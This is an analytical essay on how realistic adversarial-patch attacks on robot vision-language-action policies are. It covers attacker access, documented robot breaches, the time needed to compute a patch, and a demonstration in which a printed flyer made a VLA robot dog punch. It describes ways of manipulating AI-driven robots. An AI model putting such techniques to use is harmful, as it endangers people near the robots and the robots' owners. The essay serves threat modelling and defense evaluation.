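Anyone with the weights, the instruction and the image can compute the attention maps on their own machine, so needing the maps is less of a problem than it seems. But the image has to come from the robot's camera. A visitor with a phone films the arm from another angle, so the attention map for the phone's picture would point to the wrong squares of the robot's picture. The visitor would first have to reconstruct the robot's view.

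Someone who reads a robot's status reports would get positions but perhaps no pictures. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes tests of Unitree's G1 humanoid, which sent a report to outside servers every 300 seconds. The researchers found camera and laser-scanner channels on the robot but couldn't confirm that images left it. According to their longer account, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), each report covers the robot's complete physical state. For the prefix attack, though, one report every five minutes is nearly useless. A 37-second run would contain a report only about one time in eight, and that report would give a single position, while the attack needs 30 positions in five seconds.

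An intruder on the robot's own computer could see all the necessary data but has no reason to stop watching after 30 steps. An employee or contractor has probably seen hundreds of runs. The company that hosts a model receives every image its customers send.

The prefix setting is most realistic when nobody has a recording of the scene, such as when a robot searches a collapsed building or operates on a particular patient. The opening frames are then the attacker's only look at the scene, although the attacker could have recordings of similar jobs elsewhere.

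Real observers may also learn a little about the entire run, rather than almost everything about its first few seconds as the prefix attacker does. Xueluan Gong and colleagues describe one study in which smartphone microphones near a robot picked up enough sound to identify its movements and reconstruct its workflow. In others, researchers worked out what industrial robots were doing from the timing and size of encrypted messages. An attacker who knew only when the robot usually grasps something could use that to decide when to act.

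### What outsiders have reached on deployed robots

Documented cases give some idea of the access outsiders get in practice. In February 2026, a software engineer trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller found that he could reach nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the engineer could watch their live cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of the owners' homes. He could also see battery levels, cleaning status and locations, according to IAPP's *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us*. The engineer reported the problem, and DJI has since fixed it.

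Five months later, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory about a four-legged robot. The flaws let an outsider view the robot's live cameras, manage its sensors and control its movements. One flaw also let an outsider watch the video during a legitimate session without the operator noticing. The agency knew of no fix at the time.

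Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes two more cases. One researcher gained full control of the computer that runs the movement, cameras and speakers of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Another bought two Shark vacuum cleaners and used one to take control of the other. On some models, this included access to the live camera and the stored map of the home. SharkNinja has fixed the problem, and Unitree has released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack on the G1.

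A researcher gained access to 13 million stored conversations from about 68,000 Eiliko companion robots. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he also changed one robot's memory and replies, so that it told a reporter the Earth was flat.

| Robot | Live view | Stored material | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Yes | Floor plans | Yes |
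| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Shark vacuums | Some models | Home maps | Yes |
| Eiliko | Not reported | Conversations, some photos and audio | Memory and replies |

None of these cases involved an outsider who saw only the opening of a task. Outsiders who had a live view could also control the robot, and someone who can steer a robot has little need for a patch to make it fail. The Eiliko case also shows that old sessions can be as exposed as current ones. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists 38 weaknesses in three consumer robots, including a lawnmower company's database that was open to the internet. If a company left its camera recordings open in the same way, outsiders would have access to complete trajectories.

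These cases are limited evidence about VLAs. None of the robots was reported to use one, and a vacuum cleaner may well steer with much simpler software. Most of the people who found a way in were also researchers looking for flaws, so the cases show what access was possible, not what criminals typically do with it. For example, there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw.

Remote operation can also give an attacker access to the video. Jin and colleagues trace telesurgery from 2001, when a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Such lines cost too much to use widely, so recent studies have moved to commercial 5G and fibre networks, which other people share. Researchers have already shown that they could intercept a surgeon's commands in one system. Learned policies are not yet in clinical use, but an attacker on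 a shared network could see every frame of the video. That attacker would not have to commit to one perturbation after 30 frames and could instead change it on every frame, which did more damage in the team's experiments.

### Fifty seconds of computing

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds to compute a patch on one H100 chip. At OpenVLA's usual six steps per second, the patch would be ready in time only on the Long suite, and other robots run at more steps per second.

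In the simulated tests by Wu and colleagues, eight steps took 0.4 seconds, or 20 steps per second. At that rate, LIBERO's limits of 220 to 520 steps correspond to runs of 11 to 26 seconds, and every run would end more than 20 seconds before the patch was ready.

The next table shows how many steps would remain if the attacker watched 30 frames, computed the patch and put it in place instantly. The two slowest speeds are those Zhu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA without and with their defense.

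| Speed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps per second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 steps per second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 208 |
| 3.8 steps per second (265 ms each) | 0 | 69 | 70 | 313 |
| 1.8 steps per second (549 ms each) | 97 | 163 | 173 | 404 |

The bottom row is slightly awkward for the defender, since a defense that slows the robot down also gives the attacker more time.

These figures are too favorable to the attacker, because a robot that succeeds stops before the step limit. The patch may also arrive after the grasp. In π0's undisturbed runs, the grasp comes at about step 46, so a patch made from 30 frames would be ready in time only if the robot took more than three seconds per step.

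Better hardware could shorten the delay. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues had a workstation with eight H100s. If the work divided perfectly across all eight, a patch would take six or seven seconds. That would leave about 150 steps on Spatial at six steps per second, and about 60 at 20 steps per second. Using ten frames instead of 30 should also save time, though it would weaken the attack. So computing time alone doesn't rule out the attack, at least for a well-equipped attacker.

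Printing the patch and placing it in front of the robot is harder to speed up. If this takes two minutes, which is a guess, a robot running at six steps per second would take about 1,000 steps while the attacker computes, prints and places the patch. That is nearly twice the limit on Long. Even at a slower 549 milliseconds per step, the attacker would finish in time only on Long, with about 185 steps left.

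An attacker could avoid this delay by showing the patch on a screen already in the robot's view. But a screen can change its picture at any moment, so the attacker would no longer have to commit to one pattern. A printed patch does require that commitment, but it is hard to introduce in the middle of a run.

### Saving the patch for a later run

The simplest way around the delay is to use the patch the next time the robot does the same job. If a robot repeats a 37-second task without a break, an attacker who watches the first 30 frames has a patch after 56 seconds, partway through the second run. An attacker who computes a patch from the whole first run needs another 351 seconds on Spatial, so that patch is ready during the eleventh run, about five and a half minutes later than the 30-frame patch.

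That saving would matter if the robot were about to stop permanently. If the robot will do the same job tomorrow, the attacker may as well watch to the end and collect several complete runs. They would then be a dataset attacker, who could realistically use full trajectories to make the patch. The patch could also be in view from the first step of the later run, which gives it more time to work than in the prefix setting.

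The published failure rates come from using each patch in the run that produced it, so they don't apply to a later run, where the bowl may be somewhere else. The attacks that Ye and colleagues tested lost about 4 to 20 points on new layouts. Nobody has measured the loss for a prefix patch, but it could be larger, since the patch is made from the start of one run, using only one layout.

### Attackers outside the laboratory

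Many attackers would probably not compute a patch at all. At a 2026 security conference in Taiwan, researchers from the company VicOne showed a robot dog running a VLA that took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart sign when it saw one of a smiling woman. They then held a flyer with large bold words about combat stances and hostility in front of the woman's picture, and the dog began to punch, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026). The attack used ordinary printed words rather than an optimized pattern of pixels. This was a stage demonstration with a specially trained robot, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

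The review by Xueluan Gong and colleagues suggests that attackers generally need less access to the model when they use words. Of the eight listed attacks on the model that work through misleading instructions or text, seven need only black-box access. Of the seven that work through what the camera sees, three need white-box access, two need black-box access, and two, which put readable text into the scene, need none. Someone able to stand a printed board in front of a robot might therefore do better to write on it, at least if the policy responds to written words. Gong and colleagues add that visible placement and sensitivity to viewing angle limit the practical use of visual attacks in general.

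Research attention also differs from the pattern of reported flaws. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 attack records by where the attacker first enters the system. Perception and action output drew the most research, while networking and long-term memory drew little. The team warns that such counts measure what researchers find interesting, not how likely an attack is.

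A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026 covers publicly disclosed weaknesses instead. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in 897 of the 1,134 records assessed, an attacker could act over a network or from nearby, while only eight required touching the hardware. The records cover drones and AI software as well as robots, and only 127 of the 255 specifically about robots had a confirmed fix. Disclosed flaws are a biased sample too, because the people who search for them mostly test software and network connections, and a VLA's weakness to patches may never be entered in such a database.

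An adversarial patch has the advantage of being harder to defend against than a hole in a cloud service, which the company can close in a day without its customers doing anything. If a policy misreads a certain pattern, retraining it takes longer and may not work. A patch also needs no break-in if the robot runs a public model, so it could suit an attacker who can walk into the room but can't break into networks. That attacker is unlikely to have live readings of the gripper's position.

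### Testing against the strongest attacker

Testing robots against an attacker who sees the whole trajectory would be worthwhile even if no real attacker could see it. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key, because other secrets tend to leak. The weights of a robot's policy and recordings of its work also tend to leak.

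More information can never hurt an attacker who uses it perfectly. Write $D(p, \omega)$ for the damage that patch $p$ does in a run, where $\omega$ stands for everything that varies between runs, such as the layout and chance events. If all attackers choose from the same patches and put them in at the same step, then:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_p D(p,\omega)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\max_p \mathbb{E}\left[D(p,\omega) \mid x_1,\dots,x_K\right]\right] \ge \max_p \mathbb{E}\left[D(p,\omega)\right]$$

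The attacker on the left knows in advance exactly how the run will go and picks the best patch for it. The one in the middle sees the first $K$ frames and picks the patch with the best average over the ways the run could continue. The one on the right sees nothing of this run and picks the patch with the best average over all runs.

For example, suppose runs come in two equally common types. Patch A ruins every run of one type and 20 percent of the other, patch B does the reverse, and patch C ruins 70 percent of both. An adversary who sees none of the run does best with C, because A and B each average only 60 percent. How much the opening frames help depends on how early the two types can be told apart.

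| Attacker | Types differ in where the bowl starts | Types differ in whether someone moves the plate at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing of this run | 70% | 70% |
| Sees the first 30 frames | 100% | 70% |
| Knows the whole run | 100% | 100% |

In the bowl case, the opening is as good as the whole run. In the plate case, it is worthless.

The attacker in the middle of the inequality must know how runs tend to continue, which normally requires recordings of other runs. The prefix attacker of Xiaofei Wang and colleagues has no such recordings, so the inequality doesn't place it above a dataset attacker. The inequality also applies to perfect attackers, whereas real optimization methods can do worse with more frames, as the older attacks did on Spatial with 40 frames instead of 30. "Upper bound" therefore correctly describes the best possible attack with full access, but not any particular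 published one.

The inequality is a reason to test a defense against the most informed attacker first. A defense that holds against every patch such an attacker could choose also holds against anyone who knows less. CertVLA takes this approach by certifying an action against all patches up to a certain size, however the attacker chose them. Tests against weak attackers can make a defense look stronger than it is. JPEG compression, for example, looked like a better defense against Tae and Lee's gripper patch before the attacker took compression into account.

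An attack is better evidence that robots are in danger if a weak attacker can carry it out. Many people could use an attack that needs no weights or recordings and only a glimpse of the run. The prefix attack doesn't need the later frames, but it still needs the gradients, attention maps and gripper positions. A version that worked from a phone video, on a model the attacker had never seen, would be much more worrying, even with a failure rate well below 81 percent.

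A company with a limited security budget also needs to know which attacks are likely. It can't decide from worst-case tests whether to retrain its policy first or secure the account that shows every robot's camera. The cases reported so far suggest that it should usually secure the account first.
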